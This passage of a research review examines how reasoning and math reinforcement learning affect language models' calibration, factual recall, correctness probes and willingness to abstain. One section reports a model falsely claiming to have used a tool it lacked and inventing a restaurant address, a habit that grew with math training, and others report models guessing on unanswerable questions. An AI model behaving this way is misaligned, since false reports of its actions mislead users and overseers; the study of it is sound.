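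| Trace | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Also without hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Only support for the answer | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing exploration and backtracking raised ECE on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161, while removing the reasoning about confidence raised it only to 0.063. Yoon and colleagues conclude that exploring alternatives matters most. These figures somewhat exaggerate the effect of exploration, because the traces that scored 0.161 contain only supporting material and so also lack the hedges and the reasoning about confidence. The increase from 0.063 to 0.161 is a fairer measure, and removing only the hedges already produces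 about half of it.

Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed between 72% and 73% in all four versions with a trace, so the edits mainly changed confidence. Adding accuracy to ECE, as before, gives an average confidence of about 0.79 without the reasoning about confidence, about 0.89 with only the supporting material, and about 0.85 with no trace. A one-sided argument for an answer therefore seems to have made the model more confident than no argument did, though its accuracy was only 3 points higher.

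The effect on ranking is less clear. When the hedges were already removed, removing the alternatives too lowered AUROC by 0.10 on TriviaQA and 0.06 on NonambigQA, which suggests that comparing candidates helps the model tell right answers from wrong ones. But removing only the hedges also improved ranking compared with the original. Yoon and colleagues found that with this version, the model nearly always stated 65% or 95% confidence on TriviaQA, and its answers at 95% were usually right. GPT-4.1 may also have affected the result, since it probably knew many of the answers and could have worded traces with right answers more firmly when editing them. A manual inspection of 100 edited traces found that most were faithful to the originals, but it could easily have missed such small differences.

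The researchers also cut traces off at every tenth of their length and asked the model for an answer and a confidence. In reasoning models, calibration and ranking improved steadily as the trace went on, although the trend in Qwen3's ECE wasn't statistically significant. Instruct models mostly showed no trend, and some got worse.

Instruct models can benefit from the same style of reasoning without being trained for it. Yoon and colleagues showed three instruct models examples of R1-Distill's traces and had them reason in the same style. They measured the gains against a two-turn prompt, which produced worse rankings for these models than the ordinary prompt did. AUROC still improved over the ordinary prompt in five of six comparisons. For GLM-4 on TriviaQA, it rose from 0.675 to 0.796.

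The Bayes example also suggests why forcing models to reason for longer didn't reliably improve calibration. The extra reasoning may repeat earlier checks, which adds little information compared with a new check.

### How reasoning helps a model recall facts

The asymmetry concerns checking an answer, but reasoning can also help a model find the right one. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They tested the models on SimpleQA Verified and on 1,000 template questions from EntityQuestions, such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

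They sampled 100 answers to each question and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. If c of n sampled answers are right, the estimate for one question is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 of 100 answers are right, pass@1 is 2%, pass@10 is 19% and pass@50 is 75%. A high value at large k shows that the model can produce the right answer, even if it rarely does.

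Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. The gains were no larger on questions labelled as needing several steps, so breaking questions down was probably not the main cause. But pass@k doesn't measure whether a model can identify which of its k answers is right, and a model can raise it just by varying its guesses more. It is therefore better evidence of what a model can recall than of how well it judges its own answers.

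#### Extra computation and related facts

Some of the improvement doesn't depend on the trace's content. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Ordinary reasoning reached about 28% and 57%, so the filler produced most of that gain. Writing the phrase only once helped less, which indicates that the model used the extra tokens for computation. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit increased with length up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

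Gemini gave 2019 as the year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the US National Inventors Hall of Fame, but with ordinary reasoning or the long filler it gave the right year, 2018. The ordinary reasoning trace contained little beyond the question and a plan to search, so a reader could not tell from it why the answer improved.

Related facts in the trace also act as cues. The researchers extracted the facts Gemini had recalled, removed any that repeated the question or revealed the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k, while meaningless text of similar length recovered much less. Gemini failed to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning but succeeded after listing the earlier kings.

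#### Stored facts that models fail to recall

These results imply that models store facts they can't readily recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) estimated how common this is, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models.

The researchers could not inspect the memory of closed models, so they used two tests of the model's responses to decide whether a fact was "encoded". In one, the model has to continue a Wikipedia text that stops just before the answer, such as an article on the Scottish band Love and Money cut off before it names the bassist, Bobby Paterson. In the other, the model sees the same text followed by a question. Thinking is off in both tests so that the model can't work out the answer at length. The model gives eight responses per test, and the fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses to either test are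 right.

To count as known, a fact has to pass a stricter test without the Wikipedia text. The model must usually answer four questions correctly, two asking for the bassist of the band and two asking for the band from the bassist. These are the results for four of the models, as percentages of all facts except in the last column:

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but still missed | Share of missed encoded facts recovered by thinking |
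|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1% | 45.0% | 19.2% | 26.9% | 42% |

The Gemini 3 models and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they missed when answering directly, but no more than about 20% of the facts that were not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. The contrast is fairly convincing, although the strongest models had few unencoded facts to test (only about 40 for Gemini 3 Pro).

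The size of the recall problem depends partly on how "encoded" and "known" are defined. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, and the Wikipedia text may help it infer the answer. A fact counts as known only if the model answers correctly in both directions and both phrasings. A model that can name the bassist but not the band therefore has a recall failure, although a user asking for the bassist would get the right answer. Almost all facts still counted as encoded when the researchers required nearly every response to be right, so the 50% threshold doesn't explain the high encoding rates. Those rates apply only to Wikipedia facts, and models may have stored far fewer of the answers to SimpleQA.

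Rarity affected recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most visited. Without thinking, it could recall only 63% of the encoded rare facts and 85% of the popular ones. Thinking added 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. A model that declines a question about a rare fact may have the answer stored, and thinking longer could make it worth attempting an answer.

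### Accuracy, consistency and confidence

Gekhman and colleagues measured only whether answers were right, and Calderon and colleagues measured how consistently a model was right across eight responses. Neither study measured stated confidence. In Calderon and colleagues' study, models trained to think were right more consistently when they did so, which rules out more varied guessing as the main reason for their gains. For the smaller Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, reasoning made at least one right answer more likely but consistent success less likely.

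If the model gives right answers more consistently, agreement between samples could become a better sign of correctness. That also depends on how consistently it repeats wrong answers, which the study didn't report. Better recall can still improve calibration by bringing accuracy closer to the model's high confidence, as happened on math.

Reasoning also helps when a model already knows the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between pairs of candidates and separately tested whether they knew the two underlying facts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew both, going from low to high reasoning effort cut its errors from 19.0% to 2.6%. When it knew one, errors fell from 39.9% to 27.7%. When it knew neither, it got 9 of 25 questions wrong at low effort and 9 of 16 at high effort, but these are too few questions to show a trend. Even where reasoning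 improves accuracy, confidence may remain a poor guide to whether an answer is right. In the same study, DeepSeek's average confidence at low effort was nearly identical for right and wrong answers.

### Invented supporting facts

The facts a model recalls as cues can be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-enabled model to verify the facts in Gemini's traces. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

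Hard questions probably account for much of that difference, since they lead to more false facts and more wrong answers. But even among traces for the same question, those with false facts ended in wrong answers more often. This doesn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, because a model that has confused two people, for example, may get both the supporting details and the answer wrong. Inserting false facts into otherwise identical traces would test this more directly.

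The more often a model finds apparent support for wrong answers, the less finding support should raise its confidence. Suppose it finds support for every right answer and invents support for 90% of the wrong ones. Finding support is then equivalent to the memory check that catches 10% of errors, and should raise confidence only from 50% to 53%. If the model treats the invented details as independent evidence, its confidence will rise much more than its accuracy.

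Several results suggest that models do make this mistake, but none is a direct test. R1-Distill became more confident when its traces contained only support for the answer, though that support wasn't necessarily false. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* describes confirmation bias in which a model became more confident in a wrong date as it reasoned.

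*Anchored Confabulation* (2026) suggests that even a true supporting fact may make a model overconfident. It used 160 questions that each required three linked facts, and supplied the intermediate answers one at a time. A score for confident hallucination rose from 0.613 with no help to 0.656 with one intermediate answer, then fell to 0.595 with two and 0.536 with all three. The last score was not significantly above chance. The initial rise is small for so few questions, so it is weak evidence of overconfidence from partial knowledge.

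Checking the supporting facts against an outside source improves accuracy. When Gekhman and colleagues kept only the traces whose facts had passed the search-based check, expected accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. Keeping only the traces that contained facts, whether true or false, raised it to 30.2% and 58.4%. A model without search can select traces that contain facts, but it would have to check those facts using the same memory that produced them.

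## Whether one internal signal covers both facts and derivations

Even if a recalled answer is harder to check than a derived one, a model might not need an explicit check. Its internal state could already indicate whether an answer is likely to be right, in the same form for a date as for an algebra problem. If so, learning to report this signal on math would also make the model's confidence better calibrated on factual questions.

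Experiments on models' internals give only limited support for a signal that covers both facts and derivations. Predictors of correctness trained on trivia usually work on other factual questions but do poorly on multi-step math. One signal carries over widely, but it measures how strongly the model favours a single answer, so it can't detect errors that the model makes consistently.

### How a probe works

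Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from these numbers, in this case whether the model's answer is right.

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest kinds. They gave a model a question and recorded the activations h at one layer before the model wrote anything. Then they let it answer and graded the result. The difference between the average activations for questions the model got right and for those it got wrong gives a "correctness direction" w, and each new question gets a score along it:

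$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}} \qquad\qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The score isn't a probability, so the researchers mainly used AUROC to measure how well it ranks questions.

Researchers test transfer by training a probe on one dataset and applying it to another without retraining. Suppose each activation has two numbers. On trivia, the average is (2, 0) for right answers and (0, 0) for wrong ones, so the probe uses only the first number. If the averages on math are (1, 2) and (1, 0), the trivia probe gives right and wrong answers the same average score, although a probe trained on math could separate them by the second number. A failed transfer therefore doesn't show whether the model has a separate signal for math, but a successful one is stronger evidence of a shared signal, as long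 as the two datasets don't also share a superficial cue such as question length.

### From trivia to math problems

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained the direction on TriviaQA. They then tested it on three other factual sets (birth years of notable people, the countries that cities are in, and Olympic gold medals), on simple arithmetic and on the word problems of GSM8K. These are the AUROCs:

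| Model | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Medals | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
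| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.680 | 0.840 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |

The direction carried over to most factual questions but performed close to chance on GSM8K. Training on all 48,540 trivia questions gave results no better than training on about 2,560, and performance on GSM8K stayed near chance at every training set size.

However, the trivia direction worked well on arithmetic, and for Qwen2.5-7B it did slightly worse on Olympic medals than on GSM8K, so its performance doesn't divide neatly between facts and math. GSM8K differs from the arithmetic set mainly in needing several steps.

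On factual questions, the direction seems to reflect something about the model rather than the wording of the question. The researchers trained a classifier using only a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate model. The direction outperformed this classifier in 17 of 18 comparisons on factual sets other than TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, the classifier did better for five of the six models.

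The direction may measure familiarity more than correctness. Among Mistral 7B's answers to questions about birth years, the highest-scoring correct ones were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. But its answer for A. A. Milne also scored very high, though it was wrong by ten years. Familiarity with a subject helps predict whether a model can recall a fact about it, but it would be of little use on GSM8K, whose problems are about everyday things like selling clips to friends. The study didn't test this explanation.

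The GSM8K result is also weak evidence about written derivations. The example answers in the prompt contained only a final number, and the models answered the same way, getting between 11% and 44% of the problems right. Even R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered without its usual long trace. The probe therefore predicted whether a model would solve a multi-step problem without writing out any steps.

### An earlier test that allowed written working

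Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had already asked whether "I know this" generalizes across tasks. They trained Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict, from the question alone, the probability of answering it correctly. They derived the training targets from 30 sampled answers per question, which included written reasoning on GSM8K. They fine-tuned the whole model and a new output for the prediction, so the predictor wasn't limited to one fixed direction.

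They trained one version on TriviaQA alone and another on four tasks: TriviaQA, arithmetic, writing Python functions, and LAMBADA, in which a model supplies the last word of a passage. GSM8K was in neither training set. The 52B model had these AUROCs:

| Test | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
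| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

As in the later study, trivia-only training transferred well to arithmetic but weakly to GSM8K. The model could write out its working here, so the ban on working can't be the only reason for the later study's weak transfer to GSM8K. More varied training did improve the GSM8K result, which suggests that some of what the model learned applies across tasks. But adding arithmetic and code to the training barely changed the result on TriviaQA. Transfer from those tasks to trivia is what matters for factual questions, although a model already trained on TriviaQA had little room to improve.

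Confidence levels transferred less well than rankings. On arithmetic, the version trained only on trivia ranked questions very well but had a Brier score of 0.194, compared with 0.042 after training on all four tasks. This version was mostly underconfident on new tasks. On GSM8K, training on more tasks improved calibration but left the model overconfident.

Kadavath and colleagues also put parts of worked solutions into the GSM8K prompts. The more of a good solution the prompt included, the higher the model's predicted chance of success. Solutions that led to a wrong answer also raised the prediction, but by less. A prediction made from the question alone misses this kind of information, which appears only as the derivation proceeds.

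### Probes during and after reasoning

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, read activations in the middle of reasoning traces. They split each trace at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find and grade the intermediate answer in each piece, and trained probes on the activations at the end of each piece. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they tested transfer among three math sets and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. MATH is the collection of competition problems that MATH500 comes from. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE:

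| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.76, 0.28 | 0.63, 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77, 0.17 | 0.74, 0.19 | 0.81, 0.31 | 0.67, 0.07 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the probes transfer between math sets but not reliably between logic and math. However, the logic probe ranked correct answers above incorrect ones better on math (AUROC 0.74 to 0.81) than on logic (0.67). Its confidence levels were much too inaccurate to use, with an ECE of 0.31 on AIME. Given these rankings, different kinds of derivation may well share a signal, though the AIME test contained only 30 problems.

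The same probing method worked much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same base model but no training in long reasoning. The researchers suggest that such training strengthens the signal. The comparison is a little uneven, because the instruct model writes short solutions, so the probe reads different text. If the suggestion is right, it would help explain why reasoning models rank their math answers better. It wouldn't imply any gain on recall, which the study didn't test.

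*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* trained predictors of correctness for five open models on factual recall, logic or math, then tested them on a different one of these domains. One kind was an ordinary probe. The other learned to predict, from the question alone, the output of a probe applied after the answer. With 500 training examples, average ECE across domains was 0.601 for the ordinary probes and 0.561 for the second kind. Neither improved steadily with more data. When the predictors were tested on a different dataset from the same domain, the corresponding ECEs for individual models were about 0.29 to 0.34 for the ordinary probes and 0.25 to 0.31 for the second kind.

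An ECE near 0.6 is very bad. The datasets were balanced to keep both right and wrong answers at or below 65%, so a predictor that output 50% for every question would have an ECE of at most 0.15. The transferred predictors were probably outputting values close to 0 or 1 for most questions, which can happen when activations in the new domain lie far from those in training. This would make the confidence levels inaccurate, but the predictors might still rank right answers above wrong ones. The cross-domain results don't include AUROC, which would measure that ranking. They also average over all pairs of domains, so they don't show how well predictors transferred from math to recall.

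Both kinds of predictor used activations from before the model answered. Within a single domain, probes did better with activations from after the answer. Their AUROC rose from 0.696 to 0.756 on facts, from 0.628 to 0.722 on logic and from 0.634 to 0.668 on math. The gain was smallest on math, where it should have been largest if working through a problem mainly adds information about derived answers. The models were instruction-tuned and had up to 32B parameters, and long reasoning might change which domain gains most.

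### Whether a failed probe rules out a shared signal

A model could represent correctness in a shared form that a simple probe can't read, or at a different layer from the one researchers chose. Results from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues give this objection some support. They picked the layer that worked best on TriviaQA. At the layer that worked best on GSM8K, the trivia direction's AUROC on GSM8K rose from about 0.50 to 0.625 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.55 to 0.642 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Picking the best layer after seeing the results inflates these higher figures. For Ministral 8B, the best layer was layer 2 of 36, so early that the probe was probably using a surface feature of the question.

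The models also had some signal on GSM8K that the trivia direction missed. Directions trained on GSM8K classified 65% to 67% of its questions correctly, compared with about 50% for the trivia direction. This matches the two-number example, with different directions for facts and for math problems.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) offer a possible reason in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They used probes to judge whether statements are true and found that a signal for factual truth appears in early layers and becomes clearer in the middle ones, while a signal for arithmetic truth keeps developing through the late layers. A probe at one layer may therefore suit one kind of question better. Transfer could also fall to chance within a familiar factual domain if the model had to count over a list of more than two items, so keeping track of intermediate results seems to be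 enough to prevent transfer.

A more flexible, non-linear probe might detect more of the signal. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks as probes on TriviaQA and tested them on two other factual sets, HaluEval and PopQA, the latter about obscure people and things. Across three models of 2B to 3B parameters, the non-linear probes had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, and beat every linear probe in five of six comparisons.

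The design of the test may have favoured non-linear probes. Bhandari and colleagues appended "True" or "False" to each answer and trained the probe to judge whether that word was appropriate. Both words followed right and wrong answers equally often, so an answer's length or style alone couldn't predict the label. But the probe had to combine whether the answer was right with which word followed it, and a linear probe can do this only if the model has already combined them. A non-linear probe could also combine the word with the answer's length, and so predict the label without detecting whether the answer was right, a risk the researchers acknowledge.

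Non-linear probes also need a lot of data. Bhandari and colleagues had more than 600,000 training examples per model. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* used only 600 training examples per domain, and its non-linear probes had more than twice the ECE of its linear ones on facts. Neither study tested whether a non-linear probe transfers between facts and math.

The objection is a good reason not to conclude that a shared signal is absent. It gives less support to the claim that learning to report confidence on math would improve confidence on facts, because training would have to find the shared signal without using factual questions. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned an entire model, which is far more flexible than a linear probe, and transfer from trivia to GSM8K was still weak.

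### Answer concentration and accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, looked at what such training teaches. They fine-tuned ten small open models, each with a probe, to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions covered science and other academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), medicine (MedMCQA) and arithmetic, and the models answered without reasoning. The accuracy on a question is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. The researchers compared it with a second quantity, how concentrated the model's probabilities are on one option:

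$$\text{concentration} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

H is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, and M is the number of options. Concentration is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. With four options, the first of them correct:

| Probabilities | Accuracy | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
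| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The first two rows show why concentration misses consistent errors. A model that has firmly stored a wrong fact gives the same answer every time, and its probabilities look the same as those of a model that has stored the right one. Concentration can reveal hesitation or guessing, but it gives no information about which option is true.

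On topics held out from training, the trained models' confidence had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, compared with 0.04 for the confidence that the untrained models stated. But on the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more closely with concentration (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), and it was high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, it correlated more closely with accuracy (0.99) than with concentration (0.84).

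Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. The held-out medical topics, such as ophthalmology, were quite different from those in training. The held-out arithmetic questions, which were multiplications by a single digit, were closer to the training questions, which included harder multiplications and easy sums. Models trained on arithmetic relied on a different signal when tested on other subjects. On arithmetic, their confidence correlated more with accuracy than with concentration, by 0.23 on average, but on the academic and medical questions it correlated more with concentration, by 0.14.

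The researchers interpret accuracy tracking as the model learning its own track record on familiar kinds of question, as an outside observer could. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) supports this interpretation. It trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU, and found little sign that either had special knowledge of itself. A model's track record on arithmetic doesn't show which dates it remembers, so this part of the learning shouldn't transfer to facts.

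Confidence began tracking concentration early in training, and this carried over to every dataset. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, confidence still tracked concentration on the academic and medical questions, so the tracking didn't come only from the model's final output. But the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic fell from 0.27 to 0.02. This drop complicates the explanation, because the arithmetic questions were no further from the training data than before. Arithmetic was also the only subject with very similar training and test questions, so the effects of similarity and subject are hard to separate.

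If training on math teaches a model to report concentration, it could still help on facts. How much depends on how often the model's wrong answers are consistent. Suppose its probabilities are equally concentrated for all its right answers and for a share s of its wrong ones, and less concentrated for the rest. Ranking answers by concentration then gives

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{s}{2}$$

The AUROC is 0.90 if 20% of the errors are consistent, but only 0.70 if 60% are. Not all factual errors are consistent, since taking the majority of 15 attempts turned many wrong SimpleQA answers into refusals. But a misremembered date will tend to recur, and if the model reported more accurately how concentrated its answers are, it would become more confident in that date, or at least no less confident.

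These results may not describe reasoning models well. The models that Yax and colleagues trained were small, chose from given options and did even the arithmetic without writing out steps. A long trace could make the final answer look almost certain whether or not it is right, which would make concentration a weaker guide to correctness. The trace could also supply the kind of signal that Zhang and colleagues found during derivations. A much more direct test of the shared-signal idea than any of these experiments would be to train a probe on activations after long reasoning about math, then measure its AUROC on factual questions answered after similar reasoning.

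## How training on math changes the tendency to guess

Even if a model has an internal signal of whether it is likely to be right, it may still answer when that signal is weak, depending partly on what its training rewarded. Reinforcement learning on math usually rewards only correct answers, so a wrong answer and an abstention get the same score.

After training on math, models decline fewer questions that have no answer, including questions unrelated to math. The evidence is weaker for questions about obscure facts, which do have answers, because the studies that compared refusals before and after training mostly used unanswerable questions.

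### The reward for guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with probability p of being right averages p points by answering and none by declining, so guessing is the better strategy whenever p is above zero, even for a one-in-365 guess at a stranger's birthday. The paper applies this argument to benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular ones it reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. The same arithmetic applies to training that rewards only correct answers.

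They propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above t:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t$$

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper mistakenly prints 2) and 9 for 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each question so that a single model could adapt to different thresholds.

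This is how an ideal test-taker would behave, but reinforcement learning may teach something else. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derived how strongly a training step pushes a model towards one of two kinds of response. If the two are answering and abstaining, and only right answers earn a reward, the expected push towards answering a question is proportional to

$$a(1-a)\,p$$

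where a is the probability that the model attempts the question and p is the probability that an attempt is right. For the same a, a problem that the model solves 80% of the time pushes 16 times as hard as one that it solves 5% of the time. Training therefore discourages abstention mainly on problems the model can solve. The formula assumes that training doesn't divide the scores by their standard deviation, as DeepSeek did. Dividing would make rare lucky guesses count for more.

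The formula also shows a weakness in the incentive argument. If a model never abstains on the training problems, a is 1 and the push is zero, because there are no abstentions to discourage. Models rarely abstain on solvable math, so the push may be small. Much of the effect could instead come from training that strengthens whole responses ending in a definite answer, if the habit of giving one carries over to other questions.

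The habit of guessing does little harm on math. Suppose a model answers every question and is right on 90% of math problems but only 5% of obscure factual questions. If each correct answer earns 1 point and each error loses 1, the model would score +80 on 100 math problems and −90 on 100 factual questions, while declining to answer any would score 0 on both. A developer who looked only at the math results would see little wrong.

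### What models learn from a penalty

Bottman and Oblomkov tested penalties by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, the set of simple math word problems. The model could answer with a number or "I don't know". It started out right on 70.1% of the training problems it attempted, so answering and abstaining were equally good on average at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. The researchers tried penalties from a quarter of that to four times as much:

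| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy at which answering pays | Test problems declined after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

Before training, the model declined to answer 2% of the problems. When trained with a penalty of 2.93 for wrong answers, it kept answering because its accuracy soon rose past 75%. With the highest penalty, it declined even problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. With the lower penalties, it still answered most of the problems on which its chance of success was too low to justify answering.

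The model mainly learned how often to answer, and only a little about which problems to answer. At a penalty of 2.93, it declined 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times in eight attempts, and 1% of the others. If training mostly sets an overall tendency to answer, a tendency that suits math will be a poor fit for obscure facts.

This model was small and trained for only 100 steps, and larger ones may learn to be more selective. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. A fixed penalty also teaches a model only one threshold for answering. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a developer who wants a different threshold generally has to retrain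 the model.

### Refusals before and after training on math

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition math problems. They used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and rewarded only right answers. In the prompts, they instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

The researchers measured how often models refused to answer two sets of math problems that lacked necessary information and SelfAware, a set of factual questions with no known answer, such as "where are all aliens located?" After training, all four models refused less often on all three sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on one math set fell from 30% to 8%. The four trained models refused 0% to 8% of the unanswerable math problems and 1% to 16% of the SelfAware questions.

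The drop on SelfAware shows that training on math can change how a model responds to factual questions, but it isn't evidence that the model became worse at judging what it remembers. You can often tell from the wording of a SelfAware question that nobody could answer it, but you can't tell from a question about when a record was certified whether a particular model has stored the date.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) found a similar decline late in the training of Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version after each stage. Fine-tuning on example responses and then on human preferences mostly made the models abstain more often when they should. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards then made them abstain less. This stage also included instruction-following tasks, so math may not be the only cause.

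### Invented tools

Training on math can also affect behaviour that involves neither math nor recall. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested models on requests that they could fulfil only with a particular software tool. The models had either no tools or only an irrelevant one, so the right response was to say that the necessary tool was missing. When asked to look up a restaurant with a tool it didn't have, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reported that it had used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

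Before further training, this model invented or misused a tool on 34.8% of requests when it had no tools and 54.7% when it had an irrelevant one. Yin and colleagues then trained it on GSM8K with GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Both rates rose as the model's math improved, even though the training data contained no tools. The researchers plotted the increases but didn't give exact numbers.

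They attribute the effect to reasoning itself, based on a separate experiment that trained the same model to use tools:

| Training | Hallucinated with no tool | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Tool use without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Tool use with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

The difference is striking, but the model that reasoned also learned the task much better, and more successful training without reasoning might have had a similar effect. Yin and colleagues didn't compare training with and without reasoning on math, so the GSM8K result shows that the habit can spread, but not whether reasoning causes this.

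### Confidence during training

Training on math could make a model guess more by raising its confidence in its guesses. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports a rise in confidence in Qwen3-8B, trained on math with GRPO and a correctness-only reward, with its long reasoning switched off. On AIME 2024, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001 (a drop in standard deviation from about 8 points to 3), so the model ended up almost equally confident in everything it wrote.

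The 0.88 confidence figure was probably calculated from token probabilities rather than stated by the model. The study doesn't specify the measure, but the overconfidence figures reported with it match the study's results for confidence calculated that way. The study defines that confidence as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. That product would be tiny for a long solution (500 tokens at 0.99 each give less than 0.01), so 0.88 is more likely an average per token. A rise in that average means that the model became more certain of each next token. This can happen because its solutions became more uniform, regardless of how confident it would say it was in its answers.

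The study also measured stated confidence, with these averages over five math sets:

| Measure of confidence | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
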